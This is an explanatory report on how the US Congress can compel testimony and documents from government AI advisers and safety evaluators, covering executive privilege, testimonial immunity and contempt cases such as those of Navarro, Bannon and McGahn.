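# Compelled testimony and accountability of government AI advisers over safety decisions

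## Who the advisers are and what they can be asked

Compelled testimony is evidence that a witness is legally required to give. Legislatures rely on it, or on the threat of it, to learn how a government reached a decision. In a typical case involving artificial intelligence (AI), government scientists test an advanced model and find that it could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Other officials read the results, a summary of them, or perhaps nothing, and then either let the company release the model or block it. A committee of the US Congress that wants to learn what the testers said must first establish whom it can question and what that person has to tell it.

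An adviser's obligations to Congress depend much more on the adviser's post than on what the adviser knows. Two scientists who read the same test results can have quite different obligations if one works in the White House and the other in the Commerce Department. These obligations also depend on which part of the testers' work the committee asks about.

### What a safety evaluation produces

In a safety evaluation, testers examine what an AI model can do or tends to do that could cause serious harm, and write a judgement of the results. The main American office for this work is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The unit has a budget of about $10 million a year. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been the Center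 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

An evaluation produces raw results (the tasks, the scores and logs of each step the model took), a judgement and sometimes a recommendation. A score alone can mislead. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without a person directing each step) that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through may mark the task as solved and miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. A committee that receives the scores without the logs can miss the same kind of mistake.

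The judgement is what the testers think the results mean. Suppose a model breaks into seven of ten practice networks. Whether that makes it dangerous depends on how closely the practice networks resemble real ones, how hard the testers tried to draw the ability out, and how much an attacker could have done without the model. Competent people can agree on the result and still disagree about all of this. The recommendation is what the testers think the government should do, such as allow the release, delay it, ask for safeguards or restrict exports. Lawyers argue over the results, the judgement and the recommendation separately, because the protection for opinions given inside an agency does not normally cover plain facts.

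Even a published evaluation may leave out most of this. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but revealed little about how it evaluates models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Outsiders cannot really check a conclusion without knowing the method behind it.

The testers also do not decide anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that no one in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to them. When the Commerce Department blocked two models from the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before, and Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. A committee therefore needs to question both the testers and the official who had the power to decide. The testers can explain their advice, including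 which tests they ran, how sure they were, and what they had no time to try. Only the official can explain what he or she read, what other factors mattered, and why the advice did or did not prevail. A tester asked about the decision may truthfully have no idea, and a cabinet secretary asked about the tests can say that the experts handled them. Committees that call only one of them risk getting half an answer and blaming an evaluator for someone else's choice.

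### The kinds of adviser

The president's closest advisers are White House assistants, whom the president appoints without a Senate vote. Stephen Miller, the most senior of them, replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff on 9 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026). Most of these assistants advise the president and do not run an agency, and presidents of both parties have claimed that the closest of them need not appear before Congress at all.

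Other advisers work in the president's executive office but hold posts that Congress created. The most important here is the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), whom the Senate confirms. Congress created OSTP in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier White House science office and President Ford wanted a replacement established by statute. Stine (2009), in *The President’s Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a study for Congress's research service, wrote that Congress can require the director to testify, while someone who serves only as the president's assistant for science may decline, citing the separation of powers or executive privilege (the claim that particular information may be withheld from Congress or a court). Michael Kratsios was the director in November 2026 and also held the title of assistant to the president, according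 to a photograph caption in Donovan (2026), *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*.

Special government employees work part-time, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, held this status as Trump's AI "czar" before stepping down earlier in 2026. The status loosens some conflict-of-interest rules but has no bearing on testimony. A part-timer who advises the president will therefore make the same arguments about testifying as a White House aide, while one who works in an agency is in roughly the same position as the agency's other staff.

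Sacks has since moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Most of its members come from outside government and often count as special government employees on the days they serve. Trump established the present council through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), and has since commissioned a report from it on AI's risks. The outside members have companies or universities to return to, and a committee can summon them much as it would any private citizen, though the White House may still object to questions about what they told the president.

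The advisers also include agency staff, which in AI means above all CAISI's evaluators. NIST (2026) announced in July that the Senate had confirmed Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University, as its director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Raman also became acting head of CAISI later that month, and he still held both jobs in November. Those who know the tests include Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom Transformer identified in mid-2026 as CAISI's head of AI safety. Such staff have no special immunity from a summons, but they do have superiors, and two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If an evaluator's written judgement goes straight to the president's aides, the administration could argue that the judgement deserves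 the stronger protection that covers advice to the president.

Intelligence officials make up the last group. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, holds an unusual number of roles. In October 2026 Trump chose him to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. The task force answers to the president and the chief of staff (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). In late November Clayton also temporarily took over the White House cyber office while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits a Senate vote (DiMolfetta, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026).

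Intelligence chiefs do testify, but often in closed sessions before the few members of Congress on the intelligence committees. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael pushes model safety towards national security, where officials expect discretion and secrecy. He seems right about the tendency, but all four leaders of the task force hold Senate-confirmed posts in bodies that Congress oversees and funds, so none of them can claim to be purely a White House aide. A committee questioning people like Clayton and Kratsios has to establish early in which capacity they gave a piece of advice.

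### Appearing, answering and handing over documents

"Testifying" can refer to three duties that the law treats separately. A witness may have to appear at a stated time and place, a witness may have to answer a particular question, and a person or an agency may have to hand over documents. Each duty can exist without the others, and a good deal of confusion about who "refused to testify" comes from treating them as one.

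In January 2026, OSTP director Kratsios appeared before a House subcommittee, where Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, asked about federal agencies' payments for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Kratsios denied any personal part in the purchase but would not say whether the subject had come up recently with the president or the Justice Department, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. A subpoena (a legal order to appear or to hand over documents) would not by itself have made him answer, since he was already testifying.

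Kratsios returned in July to face questions about whether the White House steers grants at the National Science Foundation. He said that it does not choose which proposals get money, and offered little more. FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports that Lofgren had a chart of the foundation's workflow, which committee Democrats had obtained from a source there, with a note that coordination with the White House took place outside that workflow. The chart did not prove interference, but it gave the committee something specific to ask about when Kratsios was not volunteering information.

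A committee can read the logs and scores from a safety evaluation without meeting anyone. The testers' judgement may be in a memo, but the committee may learn how confident they were, and what they left out for lack of time, only by asking. An official's reason for setting the advice aside may not be written down anywhere.

### From a briefing to a deposition

Congress has several ways of putting questions to an official. The table runs from the least compulsion to the most.

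| Form | Must the witness come? | Oath | Record | How it usually works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | No | No | Often only notes | Officials explain a matter in private to members or their staff |
| Transcribed interview | No | Usually not | Word for word | Committee staff ask most of the questions, in private, often for hours |
| Hearing | Usually by invitation, with a subpoena in reserve | If the committee wants one | Word for word | Members take turns in public, in the House normally five minutes each |
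| Deposition under subpoena | Yes | Yes | Word for word | Committee lawyers or members question the witness in private |

A committee can sometimes learn more with less compulsion. A voluntary interview with a willing evaluator may well be more informative than a hearing with that evaluator's boss, because five minutes of questioning is very little time to establish how a model behaved across several hundred test runs, and a witness can deliberately use up that time. But a witness in a voluntary interview can stop or skip a question without legal penalty. Agency lawyers also commonly sit in on interviews, and an evaluator may speak differently in front of them, whereas House rules in recent Congresses have kept them out of depositions. In any of these settings, knowingly false statements to a congressional investigation can be a crime, even without an oath.

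Committees tend to start with the mildest steps and escalate only when those fail. The early steps work partly because both sides know a subpoena could follow. The majority party controls subpoenas, so members of the minority can do little more than write letters and ask for briefings.

### The change of control in January 2027

That majority is about to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 3 January 2027 they take control of both chambers, and so of the committees and their subpoenas. Planned inquiries already include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. It is less clear who will run them. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have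 been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

Until January the Democrats can only ask. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that when Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, directed officials and members of Trump's family to preserve documents, White House counsel Will Scharf replied that the Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel anyone.

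On 16 November, Scharf, through the counsel's office, told agencies to get White House approval before their staff testify to Congress, as Caputo (2026) first reported in *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress*. Two White House offices must consent "before any agency personnel may agree to appear before any congressional committee", according to the wording quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Team Wants to Censor Officials’ Testimony to Democrats*. Unlike subpoenas, briefings, interviews and invited hearings all depend on agreement, so the instruction lets the White House veto the easier and less confrontational ways of finding out what CAISI's testers thought. IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas* reported that Scharf set no timetable for approvals and gave agencies no guidance on what to do as a congressional deadline approaches.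 It added that officials who have already left may fall outside the rule, which would include Chris Fall, who ran CAISI until July 2026. However, 5 U.S.C. 7211 prohibits anyone from interfering with the right of federal employees to give information to Congress.

Four days later Trump extended the approach to private business through an executive order. It requires federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold any communications the White House considers privileged. Those that do not comply could lose their contracts. The order covers tens of thousands of firms, and its terms would include any AI developer or outside testing company that works for the government. Congress could subpoena such a company's correspondence about a model's test results, and the White House could tell the company to withhold it.

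## How Congress summons a witness and what follows a refusal

The US Constitution does not mention a congressional power to investigate, but the courts have inferred one from the power to make laws. They reasoned that Congress would be "shooting in the dark" if it could not compel information (Supreme Court, quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026).

The leading case is McGrain v. Daugherty (1927). A Senate committee wanted to know why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute people involved in the Teapot Dome scandal, in which oil men bribed a cabinet secretary for leases on public land. It summoned his brother Mally, an Ohio banker, who did not appear, so the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. A lower court sided with Mally because it thought the senators were really putting the attorney general on trial, which Congress has no power to do. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning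 that the committee was examining how the Justice Department did its work, that Congress could pass laws on that subject, and that courts should therefore presume the inquiry was meant to help it do so.

Courts have given committees wide latitude ever since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Purpose and Adviser Immunity in Congressional Investigations* (2019), a committee need not say in advance what law it has in mind or show that the inquiry will lead to one, and even evidence of bad motives does not invalidate an otherwise proper investigation. Ralph de la Torre, the former head of a hospital chain, challenged the senators' motives after he skipped a Senate hearing that he said they had designed to humiliate him. Arnold & Porter's *Congressional witnesses must appear to invoke the Fifth* (2026) reported that the court gave this argument no weight and said that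 a witness must attend the hearing to claim the right against self-incrimination.

Congress may not investigate purely private affairs that have no connection with possible legislation, or matters that the Constitution gives exclusively to another branch. Neither limit does much to help an official avoid questions about a safety evaluation, because Congress pays for the government's model testing and could rewrite the rules for it at any time. The second limit might give more protection to a witness asked about a decision that rested on diplomacy or military command, though courts have rarely used it to block a particular demand.

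Jurisdiction can cause more trouble. A committee may investigate only what its chamber has assigned to it, and a witness is entitled to know how a question relates to the subject of the inquiry. In Watkins v. United States (1957), the Supreme Court threw out a contempt conviction because the committee had not made this clear. Jurisdiction is awkward for AI because responsibility is spread across several committees. In the House, the Science Committee oversees NIST, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, and the Intelligence Committee deals with Clayton's agencies. If Democrats do create a special panel on AI in 2027, the wording of the resolution that sets it up will determine what it may investigate.

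### From a letter to a contempt vote

An inquiry normally begins with a letter from the chair listing the documents and witnesses the committee wants and giving a date, often two weeks away. The letter has no legal force. Agencies usually respond with some of the documents, a briefing or a request for more time, and they now need White House approval before offering a witness.

Congress and the executive then bargain, a process lawyers call accommodation. In United States v. AT&T (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington said that under the Constitution both branches should look for a compromise that meets their real needs. For a safety evaluation, the Commerce Department might let committee staff read the test logs in a secure room, black out the steps for making a pathogen, and offer an interview with a senior tester instead of internal emails. Most disputes end at about this stage.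 The process favors whichever side can wait longer, which is usually the executive.

If talks fail, the committee can issue a subpoena that sets a date for testimony, documents or both. Most House committees let the chair do this alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the consent of the minority party's senior member. If the witness disobeys a valid subpoena, the committee can vote to recommend holding them in contempt of Congress, which is a crime. The full chamber then votes on the resolution. The House needs only a simple majority, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. The 56 Democratic senators of 2027 would need at least four Republicans to hold a Trump adviser in contempt, so a serious confrontation is more likely in the House.

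### Why prosecutors may do nothing

Under 2 U.S.C. 192, a person who willfully ignores a congressional subpoena, or who appears and refuses to answer a relevant question, commits a misdemeanor and faces one month to one year in prison. Under 2 U.S.C. 194, the House or Senate sends the case to a US attorney, "whose duty it shall be" to put it before a grand jury.

The Justice Department does not read that seemingly mandatory wording as requiring prosecution. In 1984 its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts, concluded that a US attorney keeps the usual discretion over whether to prosecute, and that the statute does not apply to an official who withholds information because the president has claimed executive privilege. The department has followed this opinion under presidents of both parties. In 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick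 Garland in contempt for withholding recordings over which President Biden had claimed privilege, and the department declined to prosecute him.

An AI adviser who fails to appear in 2027 on Trump's instructions would be in much the same position. The case would go to the US attorney in Washington, who in 2026 was Jeanine Pirro, a Trump appointee. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a new administration could in principle prosecute after January 2029. But Trump may have pardoned the adviser by then, and the OLC opinion would still be an obstacle.

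### Bannon and Navarro

Two of Trump's advisers went to prison for contempt of Congress, the first people convicted of it in decades, according to Roll Call's *Navarro argues contempt of Congress conviction at appeals court* (2025). Both had defied the House committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and a Democrat was president at the time they did so.

Steve Bannon had left his job as Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and was a private citizen during the events in question. The committee wanted documents and testimony about his communications with Trump over the 2020 election. He provided neither, saying that a lawyer for Trump had indicated that the material was privileged. During his trial in 2022 he offered to testify to the committee after all, as CBS News' *Supreme Court clears path for dismissal of Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress* recounts, but the jury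 convicted him on two counts and he served four months in 2024. The judge had not let him argue that he was following his lawyer's advice or that he believed the records were privileged, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Steve Bannon in bid to dismiss Jan. 6*.

Peter Navarro's case is closer to an AI adviser's, because he worked on trade in the White House during the period the committee was investigating. The committee asked him for documents and a deposition in March 2022. He told its staff that privilege prevented him from complying, and he did not appear or provide any documents. A jury convicted him on two counts in September 2023, and he too served four months.

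The appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld Navarro's conviction on 21 July 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026), the court held that only the president or someone the president has authorized can invoke executive privilege, and that a witness's mistaken belief that it has been invoked does not excuse ignoring a subpoena. Navarro could not prove that Trump had invoked it. Proof might not have saved him anyway, because he had conceded that even a real claim of privilege would not have excused a "categorical failure to comply", as the court noted in a passage quoted in KIRO 7's *Appeals court upholds White House adviser Peter Navarro's contempt of Congress convictions*. Judge Michelle Childs made a similar point at oral argument when she asked Navarro's lawyer, "You have to show up first, right?", according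 to Law & Crime's *Judges amazed by Peter Navarro's appeal and hold lawyer's feet to fire*.

So a witness who thinks privilege covers part of what a committee wants should hand over the rest and object to particular questions and documents. DLA Piper (2026) drew a similar lesson for companies, whose objections and dealings with the committee may help or hurt them in a contempt case. For example, a former OSTP official might have emails about a model's release, some to the president and others only arranging a meeting with the testers. The official could not safely withhold all of them based on a guess about what Trump would want.

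Before that ruling, the Justice Department told the court in 2025 that it would no longer defend Navarro's conviction, and suggested that the judges appoint someone else to do so. They declined, so only Navarro's lawyer argued at the hearing that December (MS NOW's *Peter Navarro had a ‘very strange’ hearing in his contempt appeal*), but Navarro still lost. In October 2026 Navarro, by then back in the White House as a senior counselor, asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Deese, 2026, *Peter Navarro asks Supreme Court to review contempt-of-Congress conviction*).

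Bannon has had more success challenging his conviction. In April 2026 the Supreme Court, at the Justice Department's request, set aside the appeals court ruling that had upheld it, so that prosecutors could ask for the case to be dismissed. The trial judge, Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, refused on 26 August because prosecutors had not properly explained why they wanted a dismissal. Associated Press' *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026) noted that he left them free to try again, and that a dismissal would be largely symbolic because Bannon has already served his sentence.

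The Justice Department asked again on 5 November for Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress conviction to be dismissed, this time giving reasons. Mallin's *DOJ again moves to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress conviction* quotes the department's view that it is not "appropriate to pursue" contempt charges against a former presidential adviser who defied the January 6 committee out of "an asserted belief" that privilege protected him. Bannon's lawyers did not object, so neither side was defending the verdict. The request was still before Nichols when KBIA's *Both sides now?* (2026) described it on 11 November.

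The filing has practical consequences for future witnesses. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026) pointed out that it came just as Democrats were preparing to take over the subpoena power. Under the Navarro ruling, a mistaken belief in privilege is no defense in court, but the department has now in effect told advisers that such a belief may spare them prosecution while Trump is president.

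### Lawsuits, arrest and the budget

Congress can bypass the prosecutors and ask a judge to order the witness to comply. Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can seek such an order from the federal court in Washington, but the statute excludes executive officials acting in their official capacity when the executive has authorized their refusal on governmental grounds. The Senate could therefore use the statute against an AI company or an outside testing firm, but not against Kratsios or Clayton if the White House had told them to refuse.

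The House has no such statute but has sued officials anyway, with mixed results and long delays. Its suit over the testimony of Don McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, ended in a settlement and a private interview in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so a witness can often win by delaying. When Trump sued in November 2022 to block a subpoena from the January 6 committee, Point of Order's *How Should the January 6 Committee Respond to Trump’s Lawsuit?* concluded that his claims would probably lose if a court decided them, but that the committee would almost certainly expire first. The committee withdrew the subpoena the next month. A House committee that subpoenas an AI adviser in February 2027 will have less than two years to obtain an answer, including any appeals.

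Either chamber can also arrest a witness itself, as the Senate did with Mally Daugherty. The Senate last did so in the 1930s, when it held the lawyer William MacCracken for ten days because he had let clients remove subpoenaed papers. This is in theory Congress's strongest power over a witness because it requires no help from the executive. But the chamber's sergeant-at-arms would have to seize an official whom armed federal agents may be guarding, and the House could not hold anyone past the end of its session. Some members have proposed fines instead, but a Republican resolution to fine Garland $10,000 a day failed narrowly in July 2024, when several Republicans voted against it.

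The remaining option is political pressure. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee until someone else testifies. In 1972, President Nixon did not want his assistant Peter Flanigan to appear before the Senate Judiciary Committee, which was considering Richard Kleindienst's nomination as attorney general. Senators made it clear that they would not advance the nomination unless Flanigan testified, and he did, on limited subjects. Senate Democrats could try the same in 2027 with the nomination of Kirsten Davies to lead the White House cyber office, if it is still open. The threat is weaker now because presidents fill posts with temporary heads for long periods, and Clayton is already running that office.

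Congress can also withhold money, because the executive cannot spend what Congress has not appropriated. A single paragraph in a spending bill can make part of an office's budget depend on delivering certain documents. But the president has to sign the bill, or Congress has to risk a shutdown. A committee can also easily cut the wrong budget. Cutting CAISSI's small budget to punish secrecy would mostly hurt the testers, whose work the committee wants to see, so it makes more sense to cut the budget of the office that ordered the secrecy.

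### Musk, Huang and the majority

A committee normally subpoenas a witness, or acts on a refusal, only when its majority wants to. In June 2025, days after Elon Musk left his post as a part-time government adviser, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the government's use of AI. Democrats moved to subpoena Musk, whose team had been feeding federal data into AI tools. Republicans voted the motion down, so no court had to consider whether he was immune or which of his conversations with Trump were privileged.

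Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a member of PCAST, resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after disclosures about an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The company reinstated him after Trump and Vice President Vance intervened. On 1 December he sat for a transcribed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House's select committee on China. It lasted nearly 12 hours, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), and two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Republicans chaired all three committees, and they were worried enough about chips reaching China to question Huang while the president was openly defending him.

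In the interview, members asked Huang about his contacts with Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, and the Republican chairmen complained of his "willful blindness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He told the committees that he routinely deleted messages but could not recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump.

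A member of the president's science council might well have given advice on these matters, but neither KPBS's nor the Los Angeles Times' description of the transcript mentions a question about the council. Huang's prepared statement, published in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, introduced him as Nvidia's chief executive. The committees seem to have treated him as a businessman with access to the president, and the accounts describe failures of memory but no claims of privilege. It therefore remains as unclear as before how far an outside adviser can keep advice to a president from Congress.

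On 24 November four senior House Democrats wrote to Trump about Huang's seat on the council, among other things, and asked for answers by 8 December. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) includes the letter in its tracker of planned investigations. One of the four, Gregory Meeks, took part in the interview a week later, but the chairmen chose the format, and he could only request a public hearing before his own committee. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had kept that committee out of the interview.

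### The penalties for lying

Lying to Congress carries a heavier maximum penalty than refusing to testify. Contempt carries at most a year in prison. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a witness who knowingly makes a false statement, spoken or written, about something that matters to a congressional investigation faces up to five years, even if the witness was not under oath. Perjury also carries up to five years but requires an oath. ABP Live's *‘I Made 1st Move On Alice’* reported that Huang was under oath, which is unusual for a transcribed interview. If he was, a knowing lie could have brought either charge.

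Prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false. "I do not recall" is a lie if the witness does recall, but proving it usually takes an email or a colleague who remembers the witness discussing the matter recently. It is even harder to prove that an official lied about a judgement. If an official tells a committee that a model "posed no serious risk", a prosecutor would need to show that the official did not believe it. A factual claim such as "the testers raised no concerns" is easier to disprove, because a single memo could do it. Committees that want answers a prosecutor could act on if they are false should ask factual questions, such as who wrote a document and when.

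Prosecutors have used this law against career staff. In October 2026 they charged two former FBI officials, Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, with lying to the House Judiciary Committee in 2023 about investigations into Hunter Biden. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui dismissed the charges on 2 November. According to IBTimes UK's *'Cannot Be Ignored'* (2026), Faruqui distinguished an inaccurate memory from a knowing lie in a later written opinion, found no probable cause to believe the officials had knowingly lied, and concluded that prosecutors had rushed the case to please Trump before the midterm elections. The Justice Department said it disagreed and was weighing its options.

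The two officials won at that stage, but only after they had faced public criminal charges over interviews given three years earlier. An AI evaluator whose account of a test contradicts the White House's might reasonably fear the same treatment. The same department would decide whether to prosecute the evaluator for a false statement and whether to prosecute the evaluator's superiors for refusing to appear.

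## Whether a presidential adviser can refuse to appear

Some of those superiors could argue that staying away from a hearing is not an offense. Since 1971 the Justice Department has maintained that Congress cannot compel a president's closest advisers to testify about their official work. Lawyers call this testimonial immunity, and an adviser who relies on it does not attend the hearing. Executive privilege is narrower. It applies to particular information, so an adviser who relies on it attends and declines certain questions.

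In 2008 and 2019, two federal trial judges ruled on the claim that a presidential adviser can refuse to appear, and both rejected it. Both cases settled before an appeals court decided the point, so the White House can still rely on the Justice Department's opinions. The claim is much stronger for a chief of staff than for the director of OSTP. Michael Kratsios, who is both OSTP director and an assistant to the president, falls somewhere in between.

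### The Justice Department's argument

William Rehnquist, who then ran the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) and later became chief justice, first set out the legal case for immunity in February 1971, in a memo to John Ehrlichman, an assistant to President Nixon. Rehnquist called his conclusions tentative. His successors were more confident, and OLC has endorsed the immunity more than a dozen times since, under presidents of both parties. *Testimonial Immunity Before Congress of the Former Counsel to the President* (2019) is the fullest recent version of the argument. OLC wrote it after a House committee summoned Don McGahn, and took much of the reasoning from its 2014 opinion on David Simas, who ran President Obama's office of political strategy.

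OLC argues that because the presidency and Congress are separate and equal branches, a committee cannot order the president to a hearing, just as a president cannot order members of Congress to the White House. It adds that no president can do the job alone. A few senior advisers help every day to form policy and handle military and foreign affairs, and OLC describes each of them as the president's "alter ego". OLC concludes that the president's immunity must cover these advisers too, because questioning them about that work would in effect be questioning the president.

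OLC finds support in Gravel v. United States (1972). The Constitution protects members of Congress from having to answer elsewhere for what they say and do as legislators. In Gravel the Supreme Court extended this protection to their aides, because members cannot do their work without them. OLC thinks the president's protection should extend to presidential aides in the same way.

OLC rejects the alternative of having advisers attend and claim privilege when they need to. It argues that an adviser facing hostile questions and a threat of contempt may reveal confidential information, or may hesitate to claim privilege repeatedly because it looks bad. Advisers who expect such a hearing might also keep unpopular advice to themselves. OLC doubts that the committee would learn much, since privilege would cover most of what advisers know. It also worries about harassment, because dozens of committees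 and subcommittees can issue subpoenas, and each could use them to punish an adviser or take up the adviser's time.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Immunity of the Former Counsel to the President From Compelled Congressional Testimony* (2007) applied the immunity to a former adviser. The House Judiciary Committee wanted to ask Harriet Miers, who had recently left her post as President George W. Bush's White House counsel, why the Justice Department had forced out several US attorneys in 2006. OLC relied on Harry Truman's refusal to comply with a subpoena from the House Committee on Un-American Activities in 1953, ten months after he left office. Truman argued that a president who expected to be questioned later would not be independent while in office. OLC reasoned that because an adviser's immunity comes from the president's, it must also continue after the adviser leaves office.

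OLC accepts that the immunity does not cover an adviser's private affairs and that a president can choose to let an adviser testify. It also accepts that the immunity does not cover the heads of departments and agencies. Congress creates their offices, the Senate confirms them, and they carry out federal statutes, whereas the advisers OLC has in mind have no statutory authority and only assist the president.

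It is less clear how close to the president an adviser has to be. Rehnquist's test was whether the person customarily met the president "on a regular or frequent basis". Shaub (2019), in *Testimonial Immunity, Executive Privilege and the President's Authority Over Former Officials*, noted that the Simas opinion applied a different test, whether the person spent most of their time advising the president or preparing advice. Shaub doubted that the immunity reached deputies who report to a more senior aide, although President Carter kept a deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, from appearing in 1980. A White House aide who summarizes CAISSI's test results for the chief of staff and rarely sees the president would have a weak claim under either test.

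### Why two judges rejected it

The House sued Miers in March 2008. That July, Judge John Bates, a Bush appointee, ruled that she had to appear and claim privilege question by question. Bates relied heavily on Harlow v. Fitzgerald, a 1982 Supreme Court case. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, had lost his job after telling Congress about huge cost overruns on a transport plane, and he sued Nixon and two of Nixon's aides for damages. The Court gave Nixon absolute immunity from such suits but gave the aides only qualified immunity, which an official loses by violating clearly established rights.

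Harlow is a problem for OLC because the Court accepted that presidents need loyal and capable aides but still would not give those aides the president's own immunity. Point of Order's *OLC's Fig Leaf Can't Cover McGahn* argued that OLC's reasoning therefore fails even if a president is immune from a congressional summons, which no court has held. Calling an aide the president's alter ego only restates the claim that the aide has the same immunity. Rehnquist had written in 1971 that the president's exemption did not answer the question for advisers, and as a justice he joined the majority in Harlow. Bates thought the decision "virtually foreclosed" the department's argument.

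OLC answers that in a lawsuit a neutral judge can stop irrelevant or abusive questions, while a committee runs its own hearing and has a stake in the result. Archibald Cox, the first Watergate prosecutor, gave this argument some support in 1974, when he wrote that aides faced a far greater risk of reprisals in congressional hearings than in court. But cabinet secretaries also advise the president, know many secrets and face the same hostile questions, and OLC agrees that Congress can call them. Point of Order added that OLC did not seem ever to have claimed that White House aides could refuse to testify to a grand jury or at a criminal trial. The danger of rough questioning may justify rules for a hearing, such as a closed session or an agreed list of topics, but it does not explain why an aide could refuse to appear.

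Bates was also concerned that Congress might have no way to get information that nobody could plausibly call privileged if the people who knew it never had to appear. Suppose a committee wants to know what day a White House aide received CAISI's report on a model, and whether the model was already on sale by then. Neither answer would reveal any advice, but an immune aide would not have to give either.

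McGahn's case raised the same issue eleven years later. As Trump's White House counsel, he had spoken at length to special counsel Robert Mueller's investigators, including about Trump's alleged attempts to remove Mueller, and Trump later cast doubt on his account. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed McGahn in April 2019. On 20 May, the day before he was due to testify, Trump told him not to appear. The committee had argued that Trump could not reasonably object to testimony about events described in Mueller's published report. OLC replied that immunity does not depend on whether the facts are already public. By that reasoning, a White House adviser could refuse to testify about a safety evaluation even if it had been published in full.

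The case went to Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice. At the hearing she asked the Justice Department's lawyer whether McGahn's claim differed from Miers's or the Miers decision was wrong, and the lawyer answered "both". Jackson (2019) rejected both arguments in *Committee on the Judiciary of the U.S. House of Representatives v. McGahn*. She wrote that nobody disputed that an aide may withhold privileged information while testifying, but that the president's supposed power to stop the aide from appearing at all was found only in OLC's own opinions, which are not legal precedents. She took care not to decide what McGahn would have to say once he appeared.

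The claim is weaker still for people who have left the White House. Rehnquist's generation of lawyers argued partly that a president needs close advisers available at all hours, and, as Shaub pointed out, that reason doesn't apply to former advisers. Truman's refusal is also a weak precedent, because in 1846 a House committee summoned two former presidents, and John Tyler testified while John Quincy Adams gave a deposition.

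Shaub also pointed out that OLC had not explained what entitled Trump to give orders to McGahn, who was a private citizen in 2019. If Congress cannot compel McGahn to testify, he may refuse to appear, but it does not follow that a president may order him to refuse. OLC had a practical reason for calling Trump's instruction a direction, because its assurance that nobody could punish McGahn applied if he was following one. Miers's lawyer told the committee that she had no choice but to obey. That was probably wrong, or at least nobody has shown the legal basis for it. A former White House AI adviser who wants to testify may well be free to do so, provided the testimony does not break separate rules, such as those on classified information.

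### How the McGahn case ended

The Justice Department appealed, and litigation over whether the House could sue at all then lasted more than a year. In February 2020 a panel of the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that courts should stay out of such disputes between the other branches. Judge Karen Henderson, in the majority, added that she thought absolute immunity went too far. The full court reversed the panel 7–2 in August and held that the House had suffered the kind of injury that lets a party sue.

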